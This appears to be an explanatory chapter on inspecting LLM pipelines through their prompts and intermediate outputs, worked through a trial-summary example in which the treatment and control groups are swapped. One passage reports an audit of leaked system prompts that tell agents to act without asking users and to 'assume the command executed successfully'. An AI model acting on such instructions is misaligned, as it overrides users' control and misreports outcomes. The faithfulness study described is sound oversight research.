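# Inspecting LLM pipelines through their prompts and intermediate outputs

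## What an LLM pipeline is and what can be read in it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes a text and produces a plausible continuation. People direct it with a prompt, a text that contains instructions and the material to work on. Sending one prompt and getting one output back is a model call. An LLM pipeline does its task through several calls, or stages, with the output of one feeding the next. For example, one stage might pick out the relevant parts of a document, another turn them into a table, and a third write up the table. The instructions are in ordinary language, and the intermediate outputs usually are too, so a person who knows no programming can read them.

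Pipelines of this kind predate language models. Around 2010, researchers were hiring people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, and had to break large jobs into pieces that a stranger could do quickly. *Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) used these workers to edit text in a word processor. One set found passages to improve, a second proposed rewrites and a third filtered out the bad ones, because roughly 30% of the results on open-ended tasks were poor and errors compounded when one worker's output became another's input. In *TurKit* (Little, Chilton and colleagues, 2010), scripts called a function named "prompt" to send a human worker a question along with the answers so far. The system stored each paid-for answer, and the programmer could browse the stored steps. Language models took the workers' place in 2021. At OpenAI, Wu, Ouyang and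 colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, wanted people to be able to supervise tasks too long to check directly. Their model summarised sections of a novel and then summarised the summaries, and they noted that a person with the lower-level summaries could trace an isolated fact back to the book. The first version of *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2022) appeared a month after that paper. *AI Chains* introduced "chaining" for prompts, credited crowdsourcing for the idea and tested it with 20 users. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 68 papers on crowd workflows and 39 on chains.

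### A pipeline for a trial report

Suppose a hospital wants a short summary of every published trial on preventing falls and builds a four-stage pipeline to produce them. In the invented trial used as an example here, 100 patients got a treatment, 100 controls did not, and over a year 12 of the treated patients and 20 of the controls fell. The risk ratio, which is the treated group's risk of falling divided by the control group's, is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60.

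| Stage | Instruction in the prompt | Output | Output if stage two swaps the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Select | Copy the passages that give the number of patients and the number who fell in each group. | "Falls occurred in 20 of 100 controls and 12 of 100 treated patients." | The same |
| 2. Extract | Make a table of patients and falls, treated group first. | Treated: 100 patients, 12 fell. Control: 100 patients, 20 fell. | Treated: 100 patients, 20 fell. Control: 100 patients, 12 fell. |
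| 3. Compare | Calculate the risk in each group and the risk ratio. | Treated 0.12, control 0.20, ratio 0.60 | Treated 0.20, control 0.12, ratio 1.67 |
| 4. Summarise | State the finding in two sentences for clinical staff. | "In this trial, 12% of treated patients fell, compared with 20% of controls. The treatment appears to reduce falls." | "In this trial, 20% of treated patients fell, compared with 12% of controls. The treatment appears to increase falls." |

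(A better third stage would also ask for a confidence interval. With these numbers the 95% interval runs from about 0.31 to 1.16, so the true effect could be nil. The example leaves this out to keep the arithmetic short.)

The passage, the table and the comparison are intermediate outputs, which one stage produces for a later stage to use. The summary is the final result. The interface between two stages is defined by what the later stage receives. In this pipeline, each stage after the first receives only its own instruction and the previous stage's output. Stage three never receives the trial report, and stage four receives neither the report nor the table. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) uses the same strict arrangement in its experiments, and its later prompts state that the original problem is missing. A designer can loosen an interface, for instance by putting the original text at the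 start of a later prompt.

Within a single call, the model may also write something before its answer. In stage two, it might write that the report lists the controls first, so 20 belongs in the second row, and then produce the table. This is reasoning text, or chain of thought. People often confuse it with intermediate outputs, which look similar, but it belongs to one call and in many pipelines no later stage receives it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues left chain-of-thought prompting out of their review for roughly this reason, since it sets several tasks within one call. In *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens*, Rosen and Rosen (2026) similarly distinguish reasoning text from the work products that a system keeps for later steps and people to use, such as tables of evidence or lists of criteria. They treat reasoning text as transient and possibly unfaithful to what the model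 computed.

The details of a run are lost unless somebody stores them in a run record. This contains the prompts, the settings (such as temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words), the model version, the intermediate outputs and the results of any tools the pipeline used. A person can use the record to read what the pipeline did months earlier, but a new run may not produce the same outputs.

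### The swapped table

The last column of the table above results from one mistake. The passage gives the controls first, but the treated group should come first in the table, and the model fills in the rows in the order the numbers appear in the passage. The later stages work correctly on the wrong data. Stage three divides 0.20 by 0.12 and gets 1.67. Stage four puts that result into good English, so a treatment that cut falls by 40% appears to raise them by two thirds.

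Someone who has only the summary has little reason to doubt it. The percentages fit the conclusion, the wording is as measured as before, and some treatments do cause harm. The table from stage two also looks sound. Its headings are right, its entries are whole numbers, and it correctly shows 32 falls among 200 patients. A program that checks the format of each output would let it through. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) measures this gap in a pipeline with decision, audit and escalation stages. When the experimenters deliberately degraded the evidence, the outputs followed the required format more closely, but the stages got worse at the parts of their job that depended on the evidence.

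Reading the four prompts would not reveal the mistake, because all four are fine. A person can find it only by comparing the passage from stage one with the table from stage two and checking which number belongs to which group. Checking only that the numbers appear in the report would miss it, since 12 and 20 are both there. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a system that fills tables from trial publications and attaches a page and a quotation to every value. Before a value enters the table, a separate model call first works out its own answer from the cited page and then compares it with the candidate, because a number on the page "may answer a different question than the column asks".

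Swaps like this happen with real trials. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the report of IPSOS, a lung cancer trial comparing the drug atezolizumab with chemotherapy, and asked for the results in one call. In two subgroups, the model swapped the median survival times of the two arms (10.3 and 9.4 months in one subgroup, 10.2 and 8.4 in the other). Only 55.6% of the cells for overall survival were correct. The same model got the whole table right inside the team's multi-step system, which re-reads the source to correct its first values.

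It is harder to say how common the swap is. *Automatically Extracting Numerical Results from Randomized Controlled Trials with Large Language Models* (2024) lists values from the wrong intervention or comparator among the recurring errors of GPT-4 and Mistral. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024 and counted "wrong treatment group" as one kind of incorrect data. For trial outcomes, incorrect data was much less common than missing data. ChatGPT-4o with the plain prompt, for example, made 11 incorrect-data errors and 62 missing-data errors. So the swap is probably not the usual failure. But a swapped row is harder to notice than an empty cell, and Oami and colleagues count a wrong number of events among the errors that can change a review's conclusion.

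### What other systems leave to read

A conventional program can make the same mistake. In 2018 the medical journal JAMA published a trial in which a self-management plan for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease appeared to reduce hospital admissions and emergency visits. The authors later found a programming error. NEJM Journal Watch reported that the corrected analysis showed harm, with 1.4 such events over six months in the intervention group and 0.7 under usual care. *Notice of Retraction due to a programming error* (2019), a repost of the authors' notice to JAMA, traces the reversal to a step that recoded the group variable from "1, 2" to "0, 1" and swapped the two groups. The analyst had run test programs, but their output did not label the groups.

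In that case the fault was in the instructions. The file contained a wrong assignment that would have reversed the groups on every run, and someone able to read code could find it without looking at any patient's data. In the falls pipeline the instruction is correct but the model failed to follow it, though it may follow it on the next report. The pipeline's prompts are easier to read than code, but they show only what somebody asked for. Readers need the intermediate outputs to find out what the pipeline did.

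A fine-tuned classifier leaves less to read. Developers train an existing model further on labelled examples until it can assign labels such as "fewer falls", "more falls" or "no difference" without written instructions. A person can read the input report, the output label and, with access, the training examples, but what the model learned from those examples is stored in millions of numerical weights. If the classifier labelled the invented trial "more falls", nobody could tell from the label whether it had mixed up the groups or misread a number.

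Developers can train a model to return more than a label. In *Jointly Extracting Interventions, Outcomes, and Findings from RCT Reports with LLMs* (2023), a fine-tuned model returned the intervention, comparator, outcome and a supporting passage along with each label. These extra outputs showed that the model sometimes swapped the intervention and comparator. The swap was harmless because the model also flipped the label to match, just as "controls fell more often than treated patients" means the same as "treated patients fell less often than controls". In the falls example, the numbers are swapped but the names are not, so the finding becomes false.

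A single call that takes the whole report and returns a summary leaves its prompt, its answer and any reasoning text to inspect. The prompt can also ask for a table, which a reader can then check. But the single call has no interface between the table and the summary. The model has access to the full report while it writes both, so the summary may rest on the table or on something else in the report, and a reader cannot tell which. This also means the model may still reach the right conclusion when the table is bad. In the pipeline, stage three gets its numbers only from the table, so a reader can trace a ratio of 1.67 back to it.

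### Inspectability, interpretability, explanation and disclosure

Inspectability is the degree to which a person can read the instructions a system received and the output it produced at each stage. People often use the word "transparency" for this and for three other ideas.

Interpretability, in its technical sense, means understanding the internal workings of the network. Between prompt and output, the model computes with long lists of numbers called activations. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) suggests that people can read a model's written steps but not its activations because training pushes only the written text towards human language. Interpretability researchers try to decode the activations anyway. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), researchers studied models that do additions while writing only meaningless filler. They extracted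 a ranked list of words and number fragments from the model's internal state and gave it to a second model, which had to guess the numbers involved. Work of this kind might one day explain why stage two put 20 in the wrong row, but the hospital can establish that it did so by inspection, without access to the network. Some authors use "interpretability" more broadly. In *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), it covers anything that helps the intended users understand why a model gave an output, including readable intermediate structure.

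An after-the-fact explanation is text that someone requests once the result exists. If a nurse asks the model from stage four why the treatment increases falls, the answer will probably be that 20% of treated patients fell, compared with only 12% of controls. That matches the input to stage four but doesn't help find the swap. Rosen and Rosen describe final documents as "lossy" projections of the work behind them and write that a "reconstructed rationale is not the same as preserved lineage", where lineage is the record of which earlier products a result came from. Unlike the answer to the nurse, the stage-two table existed before the conclusion and was used to produce it.

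Public disclosure concerns who can read a pipeline's prompts and intermediate outputs. A hospital could store every prompt and table but let only its own staff inspect them. A company could instead publish its prompts and delete the tables. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) treats transparency as always being "for someone", and dependent on what that person needs to know, their role and their tools. The table from stage two is very useful to a statistician who can compare it with the trial report, but a patient who receives the complete log without the report would see only two rows of plausible numbers.

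## What reading a prompt tells you about what the model will do

Prompts appeal to people who want to inspect a system largely because they look like specifications in plain language. The hospital's statistician can read the instruction for stage two, and so can a nurse or a patient. It gives the task, the order of the rows and anything the model must avoid, and a reader who disagrees can propose a different sentence. But readers can rely on the prompt to predict the output only if the model does what a competent reader would do with the same words, and in the case of the swapped table it did not. Researchers have tested this assumption more widely by changing the words and measuring the effect on the output.

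### Early tests of whether the meaning mattered

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates to put around the sentences. Some gave a proper instruction, such as asking whether the first sentence justifies the second. Others asked a misleading question (is this sports news?), inserted an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes for stock, or added no words at all. The researchers gave the models between 0 and 256 labelled examples and compared how quickly accuracy rose with each template.

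Every model, including the largest version of GPT-3, learned as fast with the irrelevant remarks as with the proper instructions. Each model did worse with at least one kind of misleading question but often did well with another. Templates with no added words did far worse than the rest, so some text helped, but its meaning mattered much less than a reader would expect. T0++, which its developers had trained on many tasks with written instructions, was a partial exception. When it was given no examples, its accuracy differed between all the categories, though it still did inference suspiciously well when the prompt asked for something else.

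*Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) reports a stranger result that is easy to overinterpret. It concerns continuous prompts, which are lists of numbers that are adjusted in training and given to the model in place of words. Such a prompt can be translated into text by replacing each list with the word whose own numbers are closest. The researchers trained prompts for GPT-2 both to perform a classification task well and to stay close to some unrelated text, such as a random sentence or the instructions for a different task. On film reviews, these prompts sorted positive from negative with 91.9% accuracy, compared with 92.4% for prompts trained without the second goal, yet their translations matched the unrelated text almost word for word. Across five tasks, the average loss of accuracy was about 2% or less.

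This matters if someone tunes a numeric prompt and then uses the nearest words to explain what the prompt does. It has little bearing on the hospital's prompts, where the words are the model's actual input.

### What newer models do with an instruction

People also show part of the behaviour found in the 2021 result. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, gave the templates to people on Mechanical Turk. For the misleading templates, they picked sentence pairs for which the task requested and inference have opposite answers. In one pair, a passage explains that a male rabbit is a buck and a female a doe, and the second sentence calls a female rabbit a buck. If the question is whether the two share many similar words, the answer is yes, but someone who does inference anyway will answer no.

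People followed the misleading instructions. T0++ and Flan-T5 tended to do inference anyway, GPT-3.5 did so to a lesser extent, and GPT-4 came closest to the human pattern, with a lot of variation between templates. When the added text was merely irrelevant, both people and models ignored it and did inference, so that half of the earlier finding was not a defect in the models.

Current models are more likely to follow most of a prompt and miss part of it than to mistake the whole task, which they rarely do. According to *ComplexIF* (2026), the leading models score near the maximum on older tests that give one request with a few checkable requirements. Its own test spreads many requirements over several turns of a conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 14 models, met every requirement on 48.4% of the tasks that a program could check, and the average was 25.1%. A pipeline stage usually gets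 a single message, so the older tests are probably the better guide to a short prompt like the one for stage two.

Someone who reads a prompt with 80 rules and assumes that the output obeys them all will almost certainly be wrong. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models on writing a short essay while obeying between 10 and 160 rules, such as a required first word, a set number of paragraphs and lists of words to use or avoid. At 80 rules, almost no response from any model followed every rule. This is a harsh standard, because a model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all 80 in only 0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 1.7% of its responses. The models may therefore have been good at following each rule individually.

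Readers can also misjudge how a model will handle requirements that a prompt leaves out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising on trips and describing products) and tested models on prompts that stated only some of them. Leaving a requirement out lowered compliance by 22.6% on average, but in 41.1% of cases the model still met the unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. Models were good at meeting unstated format requirements but poor at meeting conditional ones, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Large drops in compliance after a change of model version were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

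Models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from real developers' prompts even when the prompt omitted them. Many lines in a working prompt may therefore make no difference to the output, and a reader can't tell which ones from the text alone. Stating every requirement does not solve the problem, because compliance fell by up to 19% as the prompts grew.

With some instructions, you can't tell from the output whether the model followed them. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to read each file individually, since reading files that way leaves no trace in the text the model produces. The hospital could add "check every number against the passage" to stage two, but a table with correct numbers would look the same whether or not the model had checked them.

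### Rewording the same instruction

Many studies have found that two prompts with the same meaning can give different results, so a prompt does not work like a specification. This problem is known as prompt sensitivity. In one case, relabelling the options in a multiple-choice test from letters to numbers reversed the ranking of four models.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this comes from the marking. Some tests search the output for an exact string, so that a key of "12%" would reject "12 in 100". Others never look at a written answer and only compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. The team tried 12 prompt templates on seven models and six benchmarks, and had a second language model judge whether each answer matched the key in meaning. On a set of science questions called ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma-2 had ranged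 from 25% to 90% under the old marking, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across templates. With the new marking the standard deviation was half a point. (A good marking program can achieve much the same. On mathematics problems, one that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.)

This is a convincing answer about average scores, but an average can stay the same while individual results change. If one wording fails only on the first of ten trial reports and another fails only on the tenth, both are 90% accurate, but they disagree about two reports. Hua and colleagues found such changes in their own data. When people marked the answers to a sample of questions, the verdict was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of the questions, ranging from 88% for short factual questions to 52% for a set of very hard science questions. So for roughly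 a quarter of the questions, the choice of template decided whether the model got the answer right at least once. This matters to a hospital that wants a correct summary of one particular trial.

A judge model's verdicts can also depend on how its prompt is worded. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models five wordings of each judging task, for example asking whether a reply is "understandable" or whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Repeated runs with one fixed wording scored 0.89. Across the different wordings, human raters scored 0.80 and the models averaged 0.40. The models' agreement also varied with the kind of judging. It was 0.69 when they had to decide whether an answer followed from supplied evidence, and 0.28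 for open-ended ratings from 1 to 10. These results are a warning for pipelines that use a model to grade or screen, but they do not overturn the result of Hua and colleagues, who checked their judge against human markers and found close agreement.

Reading the wordings side by side would not have helped much in predicting whether the prompts would produce the same verdicts. Human annotators considered the wordings largely equivalent, and the measured similarity of two prompts barely predicted whether their verdicts would match.

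The effect can be smaller on a plain labelling task. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a model to label work tasks as exposed or not exposed to automation. When the prompt was reworded in three ways that kept every threshold and rule, the new labels matched the original ones on 84% to 89% of 1,000 tasks. Some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs. Even so, anyone who publishes such labels can expect that an equally good prompt would have changed more than one in ten of them.

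### Prompts that a program wrote

Since small changes in wording matter and people are bad at predicting which, developers increasingly let a program search for a good prompt. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a widely used method that improves the prompts of a pipeline and leaves the model itself unchanged. It needs some examples, a way to score the results and a budget of runs. It works as follows:

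1. GEPA splits the examples into a feedback set and a comparison set, and scores the starting prompts on the comparison set.
2. It picks a candidate (a full set of prompts for the pipeline) from the pool of candidates so far. At first there is only one.
3. It picks one stage of that candidate to improve, taking the stages in turn.
4. It runs the candidate on a few feedback examples and collects the stage's inputs, outputs and reasoning text, together with a score and, where possible, a written comment on what went wrong.
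5. A language model receives the stage's current prompt and all this material, and writes a new prompt.
6. GEPA runs the same few examples again. If the average score has improved, the new candidate joins the pool and GEPA scores it on the whole comparison set. If not, GEPA discards it.
7. The loop returns to step 2 until the budget runs out. GEPA then returns the candidate with the best average on the comparison set.

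(It can also merge two candidates instead of rewriting one.)

Always picking the best candidate so far in step 2 tends to get the search stuck. Suppose the comparison set has four trial reports. Candidate A extracts reports 1, 2 and 3 correctly, B only report 4, and C reports 1 and 2. GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every report and better on one. It keeps B, despite its poor average, because no other candidate gets report 4 right. A is best on three reports and B on one, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. Later versions can then keep whatever in B's prompt works for report 4.

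Across six tasks, GEPA outperformed a reinforcement learning method, which adjusts the model's weights, by 6% on average and used up to 35 times fewer runs. GEPA's output is text that a person can read. In one example, a pipeline answers questions by searching twice, and the starting prompt for the second search was a single line that named the input and output fields. The optimised prompt takes up most of a page. It includes an explanation that the first search often covers only one of the things in question, and an instruction to look for what is still missing. It also includes a reference to the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011, which looks like a leftover from a training question. The prompt contains the lesson GEPA drew but not the failures behind it, so a reader can't judge whether the lesson was a good one.

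Susnjak (2026), in *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows*, tries to preserve that missing history. His protocol is for systematic reviews, and he tests it on the step where reviewers decide from titles and abstracts which papers to keep. The inclusion criteria and the input and output fields stay fixed, and GEPA may change only the guidance on how to apply the criteria. Afterwards the researcher saves the finished program, reloads it and checks that it gives the same predictions.

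The saved file contains the final instructions and any stored examples or model assignments. It does not contain most of what a reader would need to understand them. Susnjak therefore asks researchers to record the rest separately:

- the version of the dataset and how they divided it,
- the code that scored the outputs,
- the optimiser's settings and random seeds,
- the model, provider and software versions,
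- the logs of predictions.

The scoring code is especially useful for understanding one optimised prompt, which tells the model to include a paper when its peer-review status is unclear. The code gave 1 for a correct decision, 0.4 for wrongly including a paper and 0 for wrongly excluding one, and its written comments told the model to prefer inclusion when uncertain. So the instruction probably reflects a policy that Susnjak chose rather than a neutral reading of the criteria, and he acknowledges that 0.4 is a choice.

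The line between criteria and guidance is also less firm than it sounds. The fixed criteria cover studies that predict software defects, and the optimised prompt includes an instruction to count studies of "build breakage" and "change-proneness". That may be sensible, but a strict reviewer could call it a change of scope, and would notice it only by comparing the new prompt with the criteria. The gains were small in any case. The best-balanced setting raised accuracy from 78.8% to 79.7%, which is well within the variation between runs, and the largest budget did worse than a moderate one.

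### Text that the reader does not see

A reader may not have the whole prompt, because the file a developer wrote often differs from the message the model receives. Susnjak's pipeline uses DSPy, a framework in which the developer describes the task and lists the input and output fields. DSPy then assembles the message and adds its own markers around each field. Several lines of the optimised prompt are instructions to reproduce these markers exactly, and they would make little sense to someone who had seen only the developer's description. An easy fix is to store the assembled message in the run record along with the template.

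It is harder to fix when a company adds the text. Most commercial AI products put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer, before anything the user types. If a hospital employee pasted the comparison from stage three into a chat product and asked for a summary, the hospital would have a record of the request but not of the company's instructions. Those instructions can affect whether the result is reliable. For example, one product's system prompt includes an instruction to "assume the terminal executed the command successfully and proceed" if a command does not produce the expected output.

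That example comes from *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the system prompts of 88 commercial products. Companies rarely publish these prompts, both to protect their designs and to make attacks harder, so the team took them from six online collections of leaked or disclosed prompts. The audit works sentence by sentence. A language model first marks every passage that might help or harm users in any of eight areas, including honesty, privacy, safe use of tools and respect for the user's choices. Six trained annotators then discard weak cases and add missed ones. Three experts review the resulting set, and a passage counts as problematic only if all three agree.

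The final dataset has 2,346 protective entries and 74 problematic ones. A passage that bears on two of the eight counts makes two entries. All but one of the products had at least one protective instruction. Only 24% had one on every count, and 39% had at least one problematic instruction. The most common problems concerned the user's control, often because a coding assistant or agent was told to carry out its plan without asking first. The average prompt grew from about 9,000 characters in 2024 to more than 30,000 by the end of 2025.

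These figures call for caution because only 50 of the 88 prompts had a counterpart in another collection, and only 22 of those overlapped by more than 70%. The differences may arise because companies revise their prompts and collectors save different parts, so they don't necessarily mean that any prompt is fake. For example, the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 has 102,000 characters in one collection and 237,000 in another that includes the full descriptions of the model's tools. A person reading a leaked prompt may therefore be missing more than half of it.

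The counts also measure text, not behaviour. Anthropic's products averaged 62.3 protective entries and Venice's averaged 2.0, but given how models handle long lists of rules, this does not mean that 62 instructions protect users 30 times as well as two. The audit deliberately skips instructions that define a product's basic function, which are the most important ones in a pipeline. An error in "treated group first", for example, could reverse the finding even though it would harm nobody's privacy.

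Lin and colleagues propose that independent auditors review system prompts in confidence before release and that the public learn only whether a product passed. Users would have to trust the auditor's reading, and the audit would not help a researcher who needed to know why a product gave a certain answer.

### What researchers report about their prompts

Researchers who build such systems have fewer reasons for secrecy, but many still see no need to publish every prompt. For *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI*, Felix Navarro, Syriani and Arawjo (2026) interviewed 18 people who write and review papers in human-computer interaction. Most of them thought authors should report a prompt only if the paper's claims depend on it, if it was hard to get right or if others could reuse it. The prompt for a button that summarises text would not qualify if it was the first one the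 authors tried. Some systems now have dozens or hundreds of prompts, and one interviewee thought that full prompts would leave reviewers "confused and overwhelmed". Nearly all the interviewees put their prompts in an appendix, though it is unclear how many reviewers read them there.

As reviewers, the interviewees preferred a diagram of how data moves through the system, with a shortened prompt and a sample input and output for each part. This fits the evidence on prompts fairly well, because a sample output shows at least one thing the model did with the prompt. But authors choose the samples, and one interviewee worried that a successful example might be the only one in a hundred that worked. Several wanted authors to report failures too, and they wanted full disclosure in sensitive fields such as health, which would include the falls pipeline.

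Papers give the least information about how their authors arrived at the prompts. The interviewees typically tried a wording, looked at the outputs and tried again, and seven stopped once they thought the system was good enough for a user study. Some were reluctant to describe this process in print in case it made the work look careless. One recalled that a small prompt change had disrupted a live workshop, and that the published paper did not mention it.

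## When an intermediate output determines the result, and what it costs

A prompt is a weak guide to what a model will do, so anyone who wants to know how a result arose has to look at the intermediate outputs. But a table in the run record explains the summary only if the later stages used it. In the falls pipeline, the table was the only source those stages had. Many pipelines also give later stages the original document, in which case the table may not have influenced the summary at all.

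### The strict interface

Stages one and two turn the trial report x into the table m, so m = f(x), where f stands for whatever the model does in those two calls. If stages three and four have only the table to work from, the final summary is y = g(m), where g stands for what the model does in those stages. The report can then affect the summary only through the table, since y = g(f(x)). Two reports that lead to the same table therefore have the same chance of producing any given summary. This kind of interface is strict, and it makes the table evidence of how the summary was produced.

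The table contains patients and falls but not the length of the trial. If the summary gave the length as a year, a reader could infer that the model either made that up or had access to the report some other way.

If stage three or four also receives the report, the relation becomes y = g(m, x), and the model may use the table, the report or both. It could take all four numbers from the report and ignore the table. If the table and report are both correct, the record would look the same as if the model had used the table.

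A designer can open such a route by accident. A shared memory or a file-lookup tool gives a later stage access to x even if that stage's prompt omits the report. The model may also use knowledge from its training. If the table names a well-known trial, the model may recall the published result instead of working from the numbers. The equation y = g(m) still holds, because the recalled knowledge is part of g, but the figures in the summary did not come from the table.

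### Editing the table

The hospital can test whether the summary depends on the table by changing the table. Someone changes 12 to 30 in the stored entry for treated patients who fell, then reruns stages three and four. The risk in the treated group is now 0.30 and the risk ratio is 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.50, so the summary should report that 30% of treated patients fell and that the treatment appears to increase falls. If it does, the summary depends on that entry, but if it still gives 12%, the number came from somewhere else.

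With a strict interface, where later stages receive only the table, a figure in the summary that stays the same after the table is edited suggests a leak. If the later stages also have the report, the unchanged figure could mean either that the model did not use the table or that it detected a disagreement between the two and used the report's figure. The second behaviour is useful, but it leaves the hospital with a stored table that does not explain the summary.

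The edit has to be large enough to change the conclusion. Changing 12 to 13 raises the ratio only to 0.65, which would leave the conclusion the same, so the tester should compare the figures too. It also helps to run the unedited table several times, because some of the output will vary by chance. Each edit tests only one entry, so a summary might reflect a change in the number of falls but not a change in the number of patients.

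A wrong table can pass this test. The swapped table would pass because the later stages relied on its swapped rows, which made the summary wrong.

### Knowing the route but not the reasons

Even a strict interface leaves f and g unexplained. The table shows that stage two put 20 in the treated row, but not why. Redoing the division in stage three can confirm that the ratio is right, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at it. The comparison also doesn't explain why stage four wrote "appears to reduce" instead of "reduces".

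The reader and the model may also respond to different features of the same table. The table becomes part of the next stage's prompt, and rewordings that people consider trivial can change how a model responds. So a reader can know that the table determined the summary without knowing which features did. Further edits to the table, such as reversing the order of the rows while keeping their labels, can narrow this down.

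When a stage is smaller, there is less to explain about how it produces its output. A person can do all of stage three by hand in a minute, but can't do the work of a single call that turns a report into a summary that quickly. This is a major reason to break a task into pieces.

### Early evidence from question decomposition

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether a model's answer depends more on its written steps when it has to split the question up. They used a model with the same base as Claude 1.3, from the AI company Anthropic, and 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four sets. One question was whether the band the Shins formed before the band Paramore. The team compared three methods:

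- **Chain of thought.** The model reasons step by step and then answers.
- **Chain-of-thought decomposition.** In one call, the model writes subquestions (when did the Shins form? when did Paramore?) and answers each of them before it answers the main question.
- **Factored decomposition.** A separate call answers each subquestion without access to the main question. A final call receives the main question again, along with all the subquestions and their answers.

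To test whether the steps affected the answer, the researchers had the model insert a mistake into one step, rewrite the later steps, and answer again. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. The reasoning never mentioned the suggestion, so a drop in accuracy meant that something outside the written steps had influenced the answer.

| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
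|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake in the steps | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Separate calls helped most against the wrong suggestion, because the calls that answered the subquestions never received it. They added much less in the test with mistakes. Most of that increase, from 9.6% to 28.7%, came from the question-and-answer format alone, still within a single call. (What reasoning inside one call can show is a subject of its own.)

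Even with factored decomposition, about two thirds of the answers stayed the same after a mistake. Some mistakes were probably irrelevant, and many questions had only two options. But, as the researchers acknowledge, the final call also included the main question, so its interface was not strict and the model could disregard the subanswers.

Factored decomposition was 3.8 points less accurate than chain-of-thought decomposition. The experiment can't isolate the cause because the two methods differ both in the number of calls and in what each call receives.

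### What a strict interface costs

*The Decomposition Tax* separates the two. Its researchers kept the model, the stages, the prompts and the length limit the same, and varied only whether the later stages had the original problem. In the strict version, each later stage receives only the previous stage's output. In the full version, it also receives the original problem, under a heading that marks it as a reference. The "tax" is the difference in accuracy:

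TAX = acc(full) − acc(strict)

The team tested 21 open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download and run them, on GSM-Hard (a harder version of a set of school word problems) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics). Each test used 200 problems. These are the results on MATH-500 for the model with the largest tax in the main comparison and for the three newest models, with a single call for comparison:

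| Model | Strict | Full | Tax | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 40.5 points | 79.5% |
| gemma-4-12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 37.0 points | 86.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 22.5 points | 81.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 10.0 points | 71.0% |

Of the 20 models that ran the main four-stage pipeline, 17 clearly lost accuracy on MATH-500, and 16 did so on GSM-Hard. Where a single call beat the strict pipeline by more than five points, giving the problem back to every stage recovered a median of 63% of the gap, but rarely all of it. The full version of the main pipeline was still 12 points less accurate than a single call on average, and beat it in only 17 of 104 comparisons. On these tasks, a single call was usually the most accurate choice.

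The full version also makes the prompt longer, which might help in itself. To check this, the researchers ran a placebo on GSM-Hard with three models, replacing all but at most one word of the problem with blanks and keeping its layout. The placebo added at least 60% as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as the real problem did, but accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1 point. Showing the models half of the real problem recovered almost none of the lost accuracy, and showing them three quarters recovered between 15% and 40% of it. A stage seems to need nearly the whole problem before it can make good use of it.

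#### What the message leaves out

Much of the tax depends on what one stage's prompt tells it to pass on. In a three-stage pipeline, the researchers asked for either "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked", or the same plus "every relationship stated between them". They also asked for either a list or a restatement in prose. These are the taxes for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500:

| What the stage passes on | As prose | As a list |
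|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 points | 7.0 points |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 points | 36.5 points |

The same thing could happen in the falls pipeline. If stage two listed only the quantities 100, 100, 12 and 20, every number would be correct, but stage three's input would not show which group had 12 falls. For lists, the extra request lowered the tax for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard.

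Part of the effect comes from the prompts' mathematical wording. When the researchers rewrote the three-stage prompts without it, the tax for the shorter list fell by 11.5 to 35 points on each of the seven models that had shown one. But in the four-stage pipeline, the tax remained after a similar rewrite on four of five models. Asking for relationships takes little effort and is probably worth doing, but it is unlikely to gain 30 points.

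#### Where to show the problem again

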